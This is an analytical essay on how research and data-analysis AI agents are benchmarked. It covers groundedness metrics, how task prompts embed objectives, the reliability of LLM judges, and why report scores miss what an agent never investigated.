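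*Groundedness* is the share of reasoning steps whose factual content is supported by the retrieved evidence. *Recovery* is the share of trajectories that have escaped from poor evidence by a given turn. It partly depends on the outcome, because a trajectory also counts as recovered when the agent answers correctly, even if it never found good evidence. *Calibration* compares the agent's decisions about when to answer with an ideal policy of answering if and only if E = 2. Of the three, calibration comes closest to measuring the judgement about when to stop that is needed in an open investigation.

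The researchers used GPT-4.1-mini to label 28,493 trajectories from seven question-answering benchmarks under this scheme, after removing questions that agents could answer without searching. Agents trained by reinforcement learning were right 31.6% of the time when they answered with good evidence and 8.4% of the time without it. Training also cut the share of runs in which an agent answered without reaching good evidence from 63.1% to 35.3%. But the most grounded reasoning came from an untrained model with a few worked examples in its prompt, not from the trained agent with the best answers, and only 27% of the untrained model's reasoning steps had support. All of these agents were small by current standards, so the percentages may not hold for newer models.

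Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?*, found the same mismatch in stronger models. They collected 2,790 runs from GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and experts marked each stretch in which the agent made or relied on an unsupported judgement that affected its answer. These errors appeared in 97.3% of failed runs, but also in 36.9% of successful ones. In one successful run, the agent correctly named an essay on the Crimean War, although its evidence did not establish that this was the right essay. The experts could see the correct answers as they worked, which may have made them more likely to mark errors in failed runs.

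Reading trajectories takes a lot of time. Each of the seven experts in that study spent more than 300 hours on it, and automatic methods cannot yet fully replace them. The best system that Wang and colleagues tested correctly identified the first error in only 24.1% of 1,000 flawed runs. *MiroEval* (2026) scores the research process separately, then checks whether the key findings in the report match those in the process. This can catch a report that overstates what the agent found.

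### Is it wrong to guess first?

People who investigate for a living also start with guesses. A doctor suspects a disease before ordering the test for it, and Claude looked up one patient's diabetes and high blood pressure based on prior knowledge that both raise the risk of a stroke. Guessing first suits BrowseComp because its answers are easier to check than to find. On this view, a high share of queries that begin with the model's own ideas shows only that the model guesses before it searches.

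The objection is valid but incomplete. If an agent checks its candidate against every condition in the question and drops it when one doesn't fit, the answer is well supported wherever the idea came from. Step-level scoring can allow for this, and the experts who marked the 2,790 trajectories did not count a tentative hypothesis as an error. They found errors in 2.9% of the stretches where agents were retrieving information, but in 60.5% of those where agents were choosing between candidates or committing to an answer.

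A snooker question from the same study described a match by the players' scores, the referee's career and the year the loser turned professional. The agent settled early on the 2021 UK Championship final. It then used the winner's first professional year to satisfy the condition about the loser, and ran several searches on the referee without reconsidering the match. It checked its guess only superficially and kept it despite evidence against it. The low use of retrieved evidence in *LiveBrowseComp* suggests that this is common, at least among the models tested there.

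When an agent recognises the answer and carefully confirms it, it has worked efficiently, but the run provides little evidence of what it would do without a candidate in mind. An agent can also only guess in this way if it has been given a question. The snooker question lists conditions that a correct match must meet, so an agent can tell when it has found one, but a patient's number comes with no such list.

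## How do the instructions of "open-ended" tasks give the research objectives away?

Many tasks that researchers call open-ended fall between the snooker question and the bare patient number. They require a report or a set of insights, but their instructions also name the variables to compare or the problem to explain. Liu and colleagues object to these embedded objectives.

Researchers use "open-ended" in two senses. *DAComp* (Lei, Meng and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of business data work, calls a task open-ended if analysts could approach its question in several valid ways and no single answer is standard. Liu and colleagues use the term only for tasks that come with no question. A task that is open-ended in the first sense leaves the method open, but its question can still fix the subject.

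### From an exact question to no instruction

Prompts vary in how much they specify. *CIPHER* (Heuillet and Peddiraju, 2026) tested a data-analysis agent on both exact questions and looser requests. The looser requests came from *InsightBench* (Sahu, Puri et al., 2024), a benchmark of 100 business datasets, each with patterns planted in it for agents to find. The table orders prompts from *CIPHER*, *InsightBench* and DDR-Bench by how much they leave to the agent.

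| What the prompt specifies | Example | What the agent must decide | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| An exact question | List the countries whose 1982 GDP per head is an outlier under a given rule, in a given format | How to write the code | Heuillet and Peddiraju |
| A list of analyses | Analyse warranty periods and costs by model category, and how the two correlate for computers; "Provide 5 data-driven insights" | How to run each analysis and which results to report | Heuillet and Peddiraju |
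| A goal | "Analyze the discrepancy and imbalance in the distribution of incidents assigned across categories" | Which questions serve the goal | Sahu and colleagues |
| An entity | "Start analysing the user with userid=2048" | Which subjects matter and when to stop | Liu and colleagues |
| Only an environment | No request | Whether to investigate at all | |

The second and third prompts are both for InsightBench. Sahu and colleagues gave the agent a goal and a description of the data. Heuillet and Peddiraju added the exploratory questions stored with each dataset to the prompt, to imitate a data scientist who already has hypotheses and delegates the analysis. An InsightBench score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which prompt the agent received.

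### Finding planted patterns

To build a dataset, Sahu and colleagues took the structure of a real business table, such as a log of IT incidents, and generated 500 rows. They planted patterns in some columns with simple formulas. In one dataset, incidents take longer to resolve as time passes:

resolution time = 1 + slope × (date opened − first date in the data).

They filled the other columns by sampling from lists of plausible values or by having a language model write text. Annotators then wrote a worked analysis of each dataset, with a goal, a series of questions and an insight from each answer. The benchmark has 475 insights, just under five per dataset.

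Their own agent, AgentPoirot, reads the goal and a summary of the columns, thinks of three questions and answers them with code. It then asks four follow-up questions for each, so it always produces 15 insights. Llama 3, an open-weight model, rates how closely each of these matches each planted insight. The score uses the best match:

score = (1/|G|) Σ max M(g, a),

where the sum runs over the planted insights g in the set G, the maximum is over the agent's insights a, and M is the rating from 0 to 1. An irrelevant or false insight never lowers this score.

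Sahu and colleagues intended the goals to guide the agent without revealing the answers. To measure how much the goals helped, they replaced each one with "I want to find interesting trends in this dataset" and kept the data and the planted insights the same.

| Model | Score with the specific goal | Score with the generic goal |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.56 | 0.38 |
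| Llama 3 70B | 0.52 | 0.35 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.50 | 0.36 |

Each model lost between 28% and 33% of its score. Sahu and colleagues conclude that a well-made goal matters to an agent's performance. The drop also shows how much of the score depends on knowing what interested the annotators. The subject seems to have mattered more than the style of questioning, because restricting Llama 3 to descriptive follow-ups lowered its score only from 0.52 to 0.51.

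Agents lose some points for reasonable omissions. The answer key includes the insights that the finance department's goals are spread evenly across priority levels and that two employees' mix of incidents did not change while their colleagues were on leave. These would answer a specific question, but an agent looking for interesting trends has good reason to leave them out. Missing a steady rise in resolution times is a real failure, but the average scores combine both kinds of omission.

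The goal also made little difference to how the models ranked. Only the bottom two swapped places, by a margin of 0.01, although the gap between the best and worst models halved from 0.10 to 0.05. This is evidence against the idea that embedded objectives badly distort comparisons between models. But the experiment covered only four models, all from 2024 or earlier, and AgentPoirot's fixed number of questions gave them little chance to differ in persistence.

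Liu and colleagues object that planting patterns makes the task resemble information retrieval more than open-ended analysis. The comparison fits InsightBench as it is normally run, since a goal about imbalance across incident categories leads the agent to the category column. It fits less well when the goal is generic, because no cell in the table contains the trend in resolution times. The agent has to think of comparing times with dates and then calculate the trend. DDR-Bench also marks agents against facts chosen in advance, although those facts come from real documents.

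Planting a trend also allows experiments that real incident records do not, because researchers know the planted trend's true slope. Sahu and colleagues varied the slope of the resolution-time trend and found that every model missed it when the slope was below 0.1. Above that, GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo always found it, and Llama 3 found it about half the time.

The more serious limitation is that synthetic data contain little that would surprise their designers, because most columns without planted patterns are random samples or generated text. Sahu and colleagues acknowledge that their patterns may not capture the full complexity or unexpected behaviour of real business data. An agent that is unusually good at noticing what matters would have little chance to show it on these data, whatever its prompt.

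The task remains hard even with a list of analyses. Given the exploratory questions, Heuillet and Peddiraju's agent found 55% of the planted insights with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 49% with DeepSeek-V3.2. It answered 83% and 82% of the exact questions correctly, respectively. They report that InsightBench is even harder without the exploratory questions, but give no score for that version.

Their results also suggest that progress on exact questions may not carry over to looser ones. Drawing the agent's plans from two differently worded prompts instead of one raised its accuracy by 6.4 points on the exact questions and 0.3 points on InsightBench. Formatting may explain some of this difference, because the second prompt imposed a fixed structure on the plans, and the marking program for the exact questions rejects correct answers in the wrong format.

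### An open method for a fixed question

One of the 100 data-analysis tasks in DAComp is about a company with four sales regions. The agent must compare the regions, analyse market penetration and profitability in three customer segments over three years, identify the best combination of region and segment, and recommend where to expand. The marking scheme follows the same outline, with up to 8 points for penetration and profitability, 3 for the regional comparison, 2 for the best combination and 2 for the expansion plan.

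Liu and colleagues are right that this task has detailed objectives, because the agent does not choose what to examine. It does choose some of the methods, such as whether to measure penetration by sales or by orders, and whether to adjust profit margins for risk. Lei and colleagues list such alternatives in advance and mark the agent on whichever one it used.

That description fits some DAComp tasks better than others. In one task, the agent must work out how the price of diamonds per carat varies with their size and how far other factors affect the price, and it has to find those factors itself. In another, the agent must decide which types of shop a Coca-Cola sales manager should contract with more or less, but the instructions name sales targets, complaints and sales volume as the data to use. Lei and colleagues found that agents did best when asked to summarise what had happened and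 much worse when asked why it had happened or what to do next. Tasks about causes or next steps often have less specific instructions, but they also require harder reasoning, so the drop in performance cannot be attributed to the instructions alone.

Even a detailed prompt can leave out something important. In one task, the agent had to select records by educational requirements. It filtered the education column but never searched the text of the job descriptions, so it analysed 9,073 records instead of 11,838. Lei and colleagues count this as a planning failure, a category that made up about 21% of failures in the four models they examined. Execution and calculation errors made up 59%.

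In Liu and colleagues' open runs, by contrast, agents missed facts mainly because they explored too little. The two teams used different data, models and categories of error, so their results are not directly comparable. Still, one would expect this difference if detailed instructions specify much of what the agent would otherwise have to look for, leaving it mainly the calculations.

Lei and colleagues also try to allow for methods they did not anticipate. If the marking scheme expects a regression and the agent uses another statistical model, the LLM judge can assess whether the method was suitable, correctly carried out and soundly interpreted. Their rules for writing marking schemes are stricter, and give no credit for a part if the output matches no valid approach. Under either rule, a new method earns credit as a way to answer the set question. An agent that discovered a serious problem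 with returned goods might get a better grade for analytical depth, but none of the 15 points in the sales task are for the discovery itself.

### Tasks built around a published study

*DiscoveryBench* (2024) takes most of its targets from the findings of real research. It reproduces analyses from more than 20 published papers in fields such as sociology, biology and economics, and turns them into 264 tasks. It defines a hypothesis as a context, a set of variables and a relationship between those variables. Each task hides one of these three parts and asks for it, and is written so that only one answer fits.

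One target hypothesis in *DiscoveryBench* is that socioeconomic status has a larger effect on completing a college degree for women (0.4995) than for men (0.4467). The task is to find how the effect differs between the two groups. The agent must find the right columns and choose a statistical method, but it already knows the outcome, the explanatory variable and the groups to compare. A dataset with 20 variables has 190 possible pairs, and a prompt like this specifies one of them. An agent has more to discover when the task doesn't name the explanatory variable. Both kinds of task can be hard, and the best system that *DiscoveryBench* reports scored only 25%.

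A published study can shape a task even when the prompt does not mention the study's question. Suppose a designer took the college data and asked only for the most important finding. The designer would still have chosen the dataset because it supports a publishable result, and the answer key would still contain that result. If the study never looked at family size, an agent would score zero for correctly finding that family size predicts graduation better than socioeconomic status does. The score would measure how closely the agent's choice of what to study matched the original researchers' choice.

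*DiscoveryBench* reduces its dependence on the published findings by adding, as targets, other hypotheses that the data supported when the findings were reproduced. This makes the benchmark more varied, but each task still has only one target. The design was still in use in 2025, when *AstaBench*, a suite of tests for scientific agents, included *DiscoveryBench*.

Removing the question from the prompt therefore does not solve the problem by itself, because an agent that chooses its own objective can lose marks for choosing one the designer had not thought of. If the prompt states the question, it is fair to give no credit for an unrelated finding, but the agent did not choose the objective.

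*DRBench* (2025), a test of research agents for companies, is a partial compromise. It checks each report against a list of known insights and lets the agent submit up to five more insights than the list contains. The limit stops agents from copying out large amounts of material to match everything on the list. The five extra places are there because the list is not guaranteed to include every relevant insight. An agent can use them for its own discoveries without giving up a place for a listed insight, but those discoveries do not raise its recall score, the share of listed insights it found.

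### Why designers specify so much

The main reason for giving agents a goal is to make results reproducible. Sahu and colleagues point out that researchers had evaluated earlier open-ended agents with human assessors, whose judgements varied. Any dataset also raises many interesting questions, and the answers can be interpreted in many ways. If one agent studies staffing and another studies equipment costs, it is hard to say which did better, whereas a common goal makes their work comparable.

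With a known target, designers also know that the task has a solution. Confirming this can take a lot of work. For *DiscoveryBench*, reproducing an analysis from well-known public datasets took up to 90 hours per dataset, and about 30% of the attempts failed. Without this work, the designers could not have told whether an agent had missed a finding or the data did not support one.

Specified tasks can also be closer to what people want from an agent. A manager who commissions an analysis usually has some concern in mind, and Lei and colleagues had five annotators vote on candidate questions based partly on how realistic they were. The same argument applies to deep research, in which agents search the web at length to answer a request. *Characterizing Deep Research* (2025) presents 100 such requests. One is for a dataset of long videos divided into scenes, with information about how viewers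 engaged with them. Others are about whether earlier papers have already explored a research idea. Scientists need answers to questions like these, and finding them can take many searches, but the agent can tell from the request what a successful result would look like.

Realism is a weaker defence for DRACO, another deep-research benchmark, because DRACO rewrote real users' queries to make them well specified and bounded. The rewriting makes the answers easier to mark, but it also means the model doesn't have to figure out what a vague request calls for, as a human research assistant often does.

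These reasons justify using specified tasks to measure how well an agent carries out a delegated analysis, but not treating the scores as evidence of investigative agency. Sahu and colleagues describe InsightBench as a test of formulating questions, among other things. This is partly true, since AgentPoirot writes its own questions, but it writes them to pursue a goal it was given.

### How open is DDR-Bench?

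DDR-Bench still gives away part of the research objective, because its prompt contains an entity's name and a request for insights. In the hospital database, the patient's number alone narrows more than 200 million records to those of one person. The request for insights also implies that there is something worth reporting.

The agent still has to decide which of the more than 5,800 fields in the company database matter, since the prompt doesn't indicate them. But it does not decide which company deserves attention, or whether any does. An analyst searching a whole hospital database for patients whose care had gone wrong would first have to decide which patients deserved attention, if any.

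InsightBench with its generic goal belongs at about the same point on the scale, with a dataset in place of a patient. So Sahu and colleagues had already tested agents without a specific objective, as a side experiment, two years before *Hunt Instead of Wait*. Liu and colleagues mainly add much larger amounts of real data and an agent that can continue for as long as it chooses. These differences are substantial, especially for measuring when an agent decides to stop, and they matter more than the wording of the prompt.

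### Isolating the effect of the prompt

Neither comparison completely isolates the effect of specification. Sahu and colleagues changed only the goal, but their annotators had written the answer key to suit the original goal. Liu and colleagues used explicit queries, which also split each investigation into many tasks.

A cleaner experiment would keep the database, scaffold and total budget the same and change only the prompt, in steps from exact questions to just the name of an entity. Several analysts who had not seen any of the prompts would write the answer key, so that it did not favour one prompt over the others. Testing many models would show whether more specific prompts change the models' ranking or only raise all their scores.

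A second experiment could test why a goal helps. It would use one dataset with two goals, one about staffing and one about equipment, each with its own list of insights. Researchers would run the agent with each goal and with a generic request, then mark every run against both lists. If any clear goal makes an agent more methodical, the equipment goal should raise the agent's score on the staffing list above the generic result. If a goal helps mainly by pointing to the answers, the staffing goal should raise that score and the equipment goal should lower it.

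The designers could also plant one striking pattern that neither goal mentions, such as a group of invoices paid twice. An agent that reported the duplicate payments while working on staffing would have noticed something important that nobody asked about.

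## Why do overall report scores say little about the investigation?

If an agent working on staffing reports duplicate payments, that finding may not be on any answer list. One way to give the agent credit is to drop the list and have a judge give the whole report a report score, which is one or a few grades for its overall quality. Liu, Yu and colleagues, who built DDR-Bench, object that such scores are subjective. They are also limited by the report itself, which would show even a perfectly objective judge only what the agent looked into.

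### How DeepResearch Bench grades a report

Du, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *DeepResearch Bench*, gave agents 100 research tasks in 22 fields, half in English and half in Chinese. One task is to research how the world's wealthiest governments invest. Such requests have no standard answer, so an LLM judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, grades the reports using a procedure called RACE:

1. The judge reads the task and decides how much weight to give to comprehensiveness, insight, instruction-following and readability. It does this several times, and a program averages the weights.
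2. For each of these qualities, the judge writes criteria specific to the task and gives each one a weight.
3. The judge reads the agent's report alongside a reference report on the same task, and scores both on every criterion. Google's Gemini Deep Research wrote the reference reports.
4. A program combines each report's scores into a weighted total, S, and compares the two totals:

final score = S(agent) / (S(agent) + S(reference)).

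A report that matches the reference gets 0.5, which Du and colleagues write as 50. They added the reference because judges that read reports in isolation tended to give them all high marks. The formula compresses the scores, so a small gap between two scores reflects a larger gap between the judge's totals. Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *DeepResearch RewardBench*, reproduce two reports on government investment that scored 55.34 and 47.98. The judge's total for the first was about 24% higher than the reference's, and its total for the second was about 8% lower.

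A separate procedure, FACT, checks the citations. A language model extracts each statement along with the web page cited for it, removes duplicates and decides whether the page's text supports the statement. FACT then computes the share of citations that support their statements and the average number of supported citations per report. Neither figure enters the quality score. Du and colleagues also remove the citation formatting from the reports before RACE begins, because long or complex citations can disturb the judge's scoring.

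Neither procedure examines how the agent searched. The judge may also be unreliable, and its criteria may reward good presentation. Better judges and criteria can reduce those faults, but they cannot reveal what the agent did not investigate.

### How reliable are LLM judges?

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 models as judges on three benchmarks and collected about 541,000 judgments. One of the benchmarks, MT-Bench, contains pairs of chatbot replies that human experts have compared. The models' verdicts matched the experts' in 79% to 85% of cases. Since two raters will sometimes agree by luck, Norman and colleagues also calculated Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this:

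κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. A κ of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. On MT-Bench, κ ranged from 0.38 to 0.51, between 34 and 41 points below the raw agreement.

Chance agreement, which Norman and colleagues give as the reason for this gap, explains only a small part of it. There are three possible verdicts (first reply, second reply or tie), so chance agreement, pₑ, is about a third. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the raw agreement of 0.849 would then give a κ of 0.77, but the published figure is 0.51. The rest of the gap probably comes from ties. The raw figure leaves out every pair the experts called a tie, while κ appears to include them, so a judge that rarely declares a tie would do much worse on κ. On RewardBench, where one reply in each pair is always the better one, the average gap was only 10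 points. The large gap on MT-Bench is a good reason to distrust a headline agreement figure, but it does not mean the judges were mostly guessing.

A judge's rank also depends on the test items. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth on MT-Bench, which reflects human preferences, but second to last on JudgeBench, whose items have objectively correct verdicts. Claude Opus 4.6 did well on both, with a κ of 0.875 on JudgeBench.

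A judge can be consistent and still be biased. Qwen 3 8B gave almost identical verdicts when Norman and colleagues repeated the test, but replies in one position won about 69% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the judge in DeepResearch Bench, had almost no position bias. Bias towards longer replies, a common complaint about earlier judges, was very small in all 21 models, with a correlation of about 0.01 or less between the difference in length and the verdict. These results come from one set of instructions and from benchmarks of chat replies and similar short answers, so they may not carry over to research reports.

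Liu, Zhong and colleagues tested judges on 331 sets of two to four research reports, with all the reports in a set responding to the same request. They took the correct rankings from the original benchmarks' scoring procedures and had reviewers with doctorates or in doctoral programmes check them. The reviewers' own rankings agreed only 63% of the time at first, and about 85% after discussion. Seven general-purpose language models picked the better of two reports in 75% to 92% of cases, although the top scorer, GPT-4.1, had helped to produce some of the rankings. Putting four reports in the right order was much harder, and the best model did so in 61% of cases, compared with about 4% for guessing.

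When judges graded each report separately, their accuracy on pairs fell by an average of 25 points, largely because they gave so many reports an 80 or an 85. This supports Du and colleagues' decision to compare each report with a reference.

To find out why judges erred, Liu, Zhong and colleagues classified 52 wrong verdicts from three models by hand:

| Main fault in the verdict | Share of errors |
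|---|---|
| Judged by qualities that the rubric did not ask for | 63.5% |
| Lacked relevant knowledge or misunderstood a fact | 7.7% |
| Overlooked missing or invented sources | 7.7% |
| Mistook length or structure for depth | 7.7% |
| Other, mostly verdicts with no reasoning | 13.5% |

An automatic classification of all the wrong verdicts gave similar shares, with 61.5% for straying from the rubric (the marking scheme) and 5.5% for length or structure.

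The figure for length is low partly because Liu, Zhong and colleagues kept only reports whose lengths were within 10% of each other. (Their example of length bias seems to break this rule, since one report is four times as long as the other.) Many of the errors behind the high figure for straying may be differences of opinion about what makes a report good, because the judges appear to have compared the reports without seeing the rubric.

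One such pair was about whether small language models learn better from reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, or from distillation, in which they imitate a larger model. A third of the rubric's points were for explaining why distillation works better. The report with the higher rubric score covered those points, but its 21 references included repeated citations of one older model and a blog post. The other report missed those points but had 32 different references and recent experimental results, and all three judges preferred it. A reader who cared most about the evidence might have agreed.

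Small judges can fail in a more basic way. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) had one model write pairs of medical answers, one meant to satisfy a criterion and the other to violate it. The judge, Qwen2.5-7B, reversed its verdict as expected in only 37.7% of 493 pairs. Some of the answers may not have turned out as intended, although the researchers checked for this. They also found that a classifier could partly predict the judge's verdicts from the text of the criterion alone. Some of this predictability is expected, since some criteria are harder to meet than others. Qwen2.5-7B is far weaker than the judges in DeepResearch Bench, so the experiment mainly shows the risk of using a small judge.

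### Agreement with human experts

Other studies give more favourable results. Du and colleagues had three experts score four agents' reports on each of 50 Chinese tasks. A judge using the RACE procedure agreed with the experts' preferences between pairs of reports 71.3% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 68.4% of the time. A judge given only a simple instruction to score the reports reached 58.9%. Removing all the weights from RACE lowered agreement only to 71.1%, while removing the reference report lowered it to 66.6%.

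Du and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.995 between the judge's and the experts' average scores for the agents. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because it rests on only four agents and the simple instruction reached 0.989.

A Gemini model judged the benchmark's reports, and the Gemini system that came first also wrote the reference reports, which is a possible conflict of interest. But *A Tale of Two Graphs* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2026) graded the commercial systems' reports again with OpenAI's GPT-4.1, and Gemini Deep Research still led, with 52.5 to 46.7 for OpenAI's system. A judge's preference for its own family of models therefore does not explain the lead, although the Gemini reference reports still might.

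*The Alien Space of Science* (Artiles, Weiss and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.5 as a judge of reports from an automated system that runs machine-learning experiments. Fifty people with graduate degrees and relevant expertise each compared one pair of reports, with five people assigned to each of the 10 pairs. The judge agreed with individual experts in 68% of comparisons, while two experts agreed with each other in 58%. The judge matched the majority's choice on 8 of the 10 pairs.

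Disagreement among the experts limits how well any judge could do here. If a share q of experts prefers one of the two reports, two experts agree with probability

q² + (1 − q)².

Setting this to 0.58 gives q = 0.7. Even a judge that always took the more popular side would then agree with only 70% of individuals, so the judge's 68% is close to the maximum. Anyone who reliably shares the majority view will agree with individuals more often than individuals agree with each other, so this result doesn't show that the judge is better than an expert. The sample is also small, and the 95% confidence interval for the judge's agreement runs from 54% to 80%.

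Shi and colleagues found the highest level of approval for an LLM judge. Five people with research experience reviewed its decisions on 254 criteria from only 10 reports. All five endorsed 225 of the decisions (88.6%), and 97.5% of their individual responses were endorsements. But the reviewers saw the judge's score and reasoning first, and had to decide only whether these were reasonable. People will often accept a 7 as reasonable when they would have given a 6 or an 8 themselves. The study therefore shows that the judge's decisions are usually defensible, which is an easier standard to meet than independent agreement.

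Given these results, a strong LLM judge can reasonably stand in for a typical expert reader. But the experts also saw only the reports, so the results don't show whether an expert reader can assess the investigation.

### Credit for presentation

It makes sense for graders to reward clear writing, because it makes a report more useful, but users shouldn't treat the combined score as a measure of research. DeepResearch Bench II, a successor to Du and colleagues' benchmark, scores writing quality separately from the share of relevant facts that a report contains, and takes its criteria from reports by human experts. Shi and colleagues published results for several systems, including their own agent, DualGraph.

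| System | Presentation | Recall of facts | Analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research | 92.1 | 38.7 | 59.1 |
| DualGraph | 90.7 | 34.2 | 52.5 |
| Grok DeepSearch | 90.5 | 32.1 | 47.9 |
| WebShaper | 87.1 | 21.8 | 28.7 |
| Perplexity Research | 83.1 | 33.1 | 49.6 |

All five systems write well, but each found less than 40% of the facts. WebShaper scored higher than Perplexity on presentation, although it found about a third fewer facts and did much worse on analysis.

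Precise details can also make a report seem better researched than it is. In a comparison from *DeepResearch RewardBench*, one of two reports on how neural networks can keep learning had 40 real references. The other had none, but it contained details such as a "60.82% power reduction". Gemini 2.5 Flash preferred the second report and praised its specificity, "even if the specific citations are not real".

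A judge without access to current information may not notice that a polished report is out of date. In *DREAM*, Ben Avraham, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this with 20 questions whose answers change quickly, such as TikTok's legal status in the United States. For each question, they generated one report with current information from December 2025 and another that simulated a January 2025 knowledge cutoff. The current reports averaged 50.02 on RACE's comprehensiveness score, and the outdated ones averaged 50.04.

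Judges can also reject a true fact because it is new to them. Two reports on Chinese films cited the record box office takings of *Nezha 2*, about $2.1 billion. Qwen3 misread the Chinese unit for a hundred million as a billion and called the figure a fabrication in one report, but did not object to it in the other.

Test designers can address these problems by scoring presentation separately, writing criteria that a judge can verify and giving the judge a search engine. These changes would not be enough if the judge still had to rely on the agent's report alone to know what there was to find.

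### What the report leaves out

Suppose an agent investigates a hospital patient who keeps getting infections and never opens the table of microbiology results. Suppose also that the database has two versions, which differ only in that table. The table contains nothing of interest in one version, but in the other it shows that the bacteria were resistant to the antibiotic the patient received each time.

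The agent sees the same data in both cases, so if it makes the same choices, it writes the same report. A judge who reads only that report must give it the same score, even though the agent missed the most important fact in one case and nothing in the other. This is true however intelligent, fair or medically knowledgeable the judge is.

Suppose a second agent does open the table. Both agents write clear reports of the same length, with accurate figures for the patient's admissions, kidney function and prescriptions. The first recommends closer monitoring, and the second recommends a different antibiotic. A judge who sees only the first report may find nothing wrong with it. A judge who sees both will probably prefer the second, but only because one agent happened to find the resistance recorded in the table. Neither report would have lost marks if both agents had skipped it.

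The reference reports in DeepResearch Bench have the same limitation. An agent can lose marks for omitting something the reference contains, but the comparison won't reveal anything both reports omit. Such shared omissions may be common, since another agent wrote the references.

An expert reader can still notice some gaps. A specialist in infectious diseases would mark the first report down for not mentioning laboratory cultures, and a judge that writes its own criteria could do the same. This catches the omission of evidence that a competent investigator would routinely check, which makes report scores more informative on familiar kinds of task. It works less well for unexpected findings, which are much of the reason for letting an agent explore without a question. Even the specialist would have to look in the table to know whether the omission mattered.

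Shi and colleagues give an example in which an agent compared the investors Duan Yongping, Warren Buffett and Charlie Munger. The agent planned its searches from an outline and kept adding general material about Duan's philosophy, but never checked whether he emphasised opportunity cost, the value of the best alternative to an investment. DualGraph keeps a map of the concepts it has found and the links between them. The map had no link between Duan and opportunity cost, so DualGraph searched for one. A reader of the first agent's report could not tell whether Duan had said nothing about opportunity cost or the agent had not looked.

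Breadth scores are especially vulnerable to this problem. On the DeepResearchGym benchmark, an LLM judge gave the agent WebWeaver an average of 99.3 for breadth, and gave DualGraph 99.95 even without its map of concepts. On DeepResearch Bench II, the same two systems recalled only 29.6% and 32.2% of the facts. The benchmarks use different tasks, so the figures are not directly comparable, but we would expect this pattern if a judge can see how many subjects a report covers but not how many it should have covered.

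Giving the judge the agent's trajectory would help somewhat, because the judge could then see that the agent never opened the microbiology table. But any long investigation of a large database leaves most of it unread, and the judge can't tell a sensible omission from a serious one without knowing what the unread part contains.

### What factual checks can and cannot catch

Factual checks are useful because many reports fail them. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) evaluated the citations of 14 models. For 12 of the models, more than 94% of the links worked, and the frontier models mostly cited relevant pages. But the models' scores for whether the cited sources supported their claims ranged from 24% to 77%. A reader who clicked on a link and found a page on the right subject could easily trust the claim too much.

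Some apparent citation failures arise because FACT compares a claim with each cited page separately, even when the claim combines information from several pages. Between 56% and 61% of the citations in DualGraph's reports passed this check, depending on the version of the agent. When Shi and colleagues assessed all the pages cited for each claim together in a sample of 20 cases, the figure was about 90%.

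An agent can also score well on citation accuracy by writing little. In Du and colleagues' tests, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with web search had the highest citation accuracy of 16 systems, at 94%, but the lowest quality score. Its reports averaged 10 supported citations, compared with 111 for Gemini Deep Research. Counting supported citations corrects for this, but it rewards citing several copies of the same material.

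A claim can match its cited source and still be wrong, because the source may be outdated or unreliable. Ben Avraham and colleagues use the term "Citation-Alignment Fallacy" for treating such a match as proof that the claim is true. The equivalent mistake in data analysis is to treat code that runs as proof that the analysis is right. Working code did not prevent the agent in DAComp from overlooking many of the relevant job records.

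Even when every figure in a report is correct, the conclusion may not follow. Suppose an agent finds that patients who received a drug died more often than other patients, and recommends that the hospital stop using it. A grader could rerun the query and confirm both death rates. But if doctors give the drug mainly to the sickest patients, the higher death rate does not show that the drug is harmful. To catch this mistake, the grader has to examine the reasoning and perhaps run another analysis that accounts for how sick the patients were.

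A factual check also doesn't establish whether a finding was worth reporting. "The patient has been admitted 18 times" and "the patient's bacteria are resistant to this antibiotic" may both be true and come from queries that ran without errors. A score that counts verified statements counts them equally. An agent could leave out the resistance, fill its report with admission dates and average laboratory values, and still pass every check.

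### A grader that investigates

Ben Avraham and colleagues propose giving the grader the same abilities as the agent it grades. In their system, DREAM, the grader researches the user's request on the web before it marks any report. It turns the essential facts it finds into yes-or-no questions and checks whether the report answers them. It also writes questions about the report's reasoning and plans how to check the answers against independent sources.

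Human raters judged these questions on relevance, clarity and whether a grader could verify the answers. On a scale from 0 to 1, the questions about essential facts averaged 0.92, compared with 0.79 for questions from a language model without tools. The biggest difference was in verifiability, where they scored 0.91 compared with 0.73.

This partly solves the problem of omission, because the grader can find facts that the agent's report leaves out. For example, it can penalise a report on TikTok for missing a recent court ruling if its own search finds the ruling. But if the agent and the grader are similar models using the same search engine, they may miss the same things.

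DREAM's grader also starts with the user's request, which specifies what to research. If it had only a patient's number, it would have to do the same kind of open investigation as the agent, and someone would need to check that it did this well before trusting its scores.

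## How can a hidden checklist score an investigation that had no question?

A patient's doctors have already investigated the case and written down what they found, so their notes can serve as an answer key. Liu and colleagues built DDR-Bench around this idea. They gave each agent the hospital's tables of diagnoses, prescriptions and measurements but withheld the clinical notes. When the agent had finished, an LLM checker compared its findings with a checklist of facts from those notes.

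A hidden checklist avoids a major weakness of report scores. If the notes mention that a patient's bacteria were resistant to an antibiotic, an agent that never opened the microbiology table can lose credit even if its report looks good. The agent's instructions also don't have to mention the facts on the checklist.

### What the agent receives and records

The agent has SQL and Python tools and the name or number of a patient, person or company. It also has general instructions to see what data are available, call one tool per turn and make its queries more complex as it goes.

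Liu and colleagues collect the findings in two forms. After each turn, a separate prompt gives the same model its latest reasoning and the tool's result. The model writes one to three sentences about what they reveal, or "NO INSIGHT" if they reveal nothing. The agent's own record of the run does not include these notes. When the agent decides to stop, it writes a final report on everything it has found.

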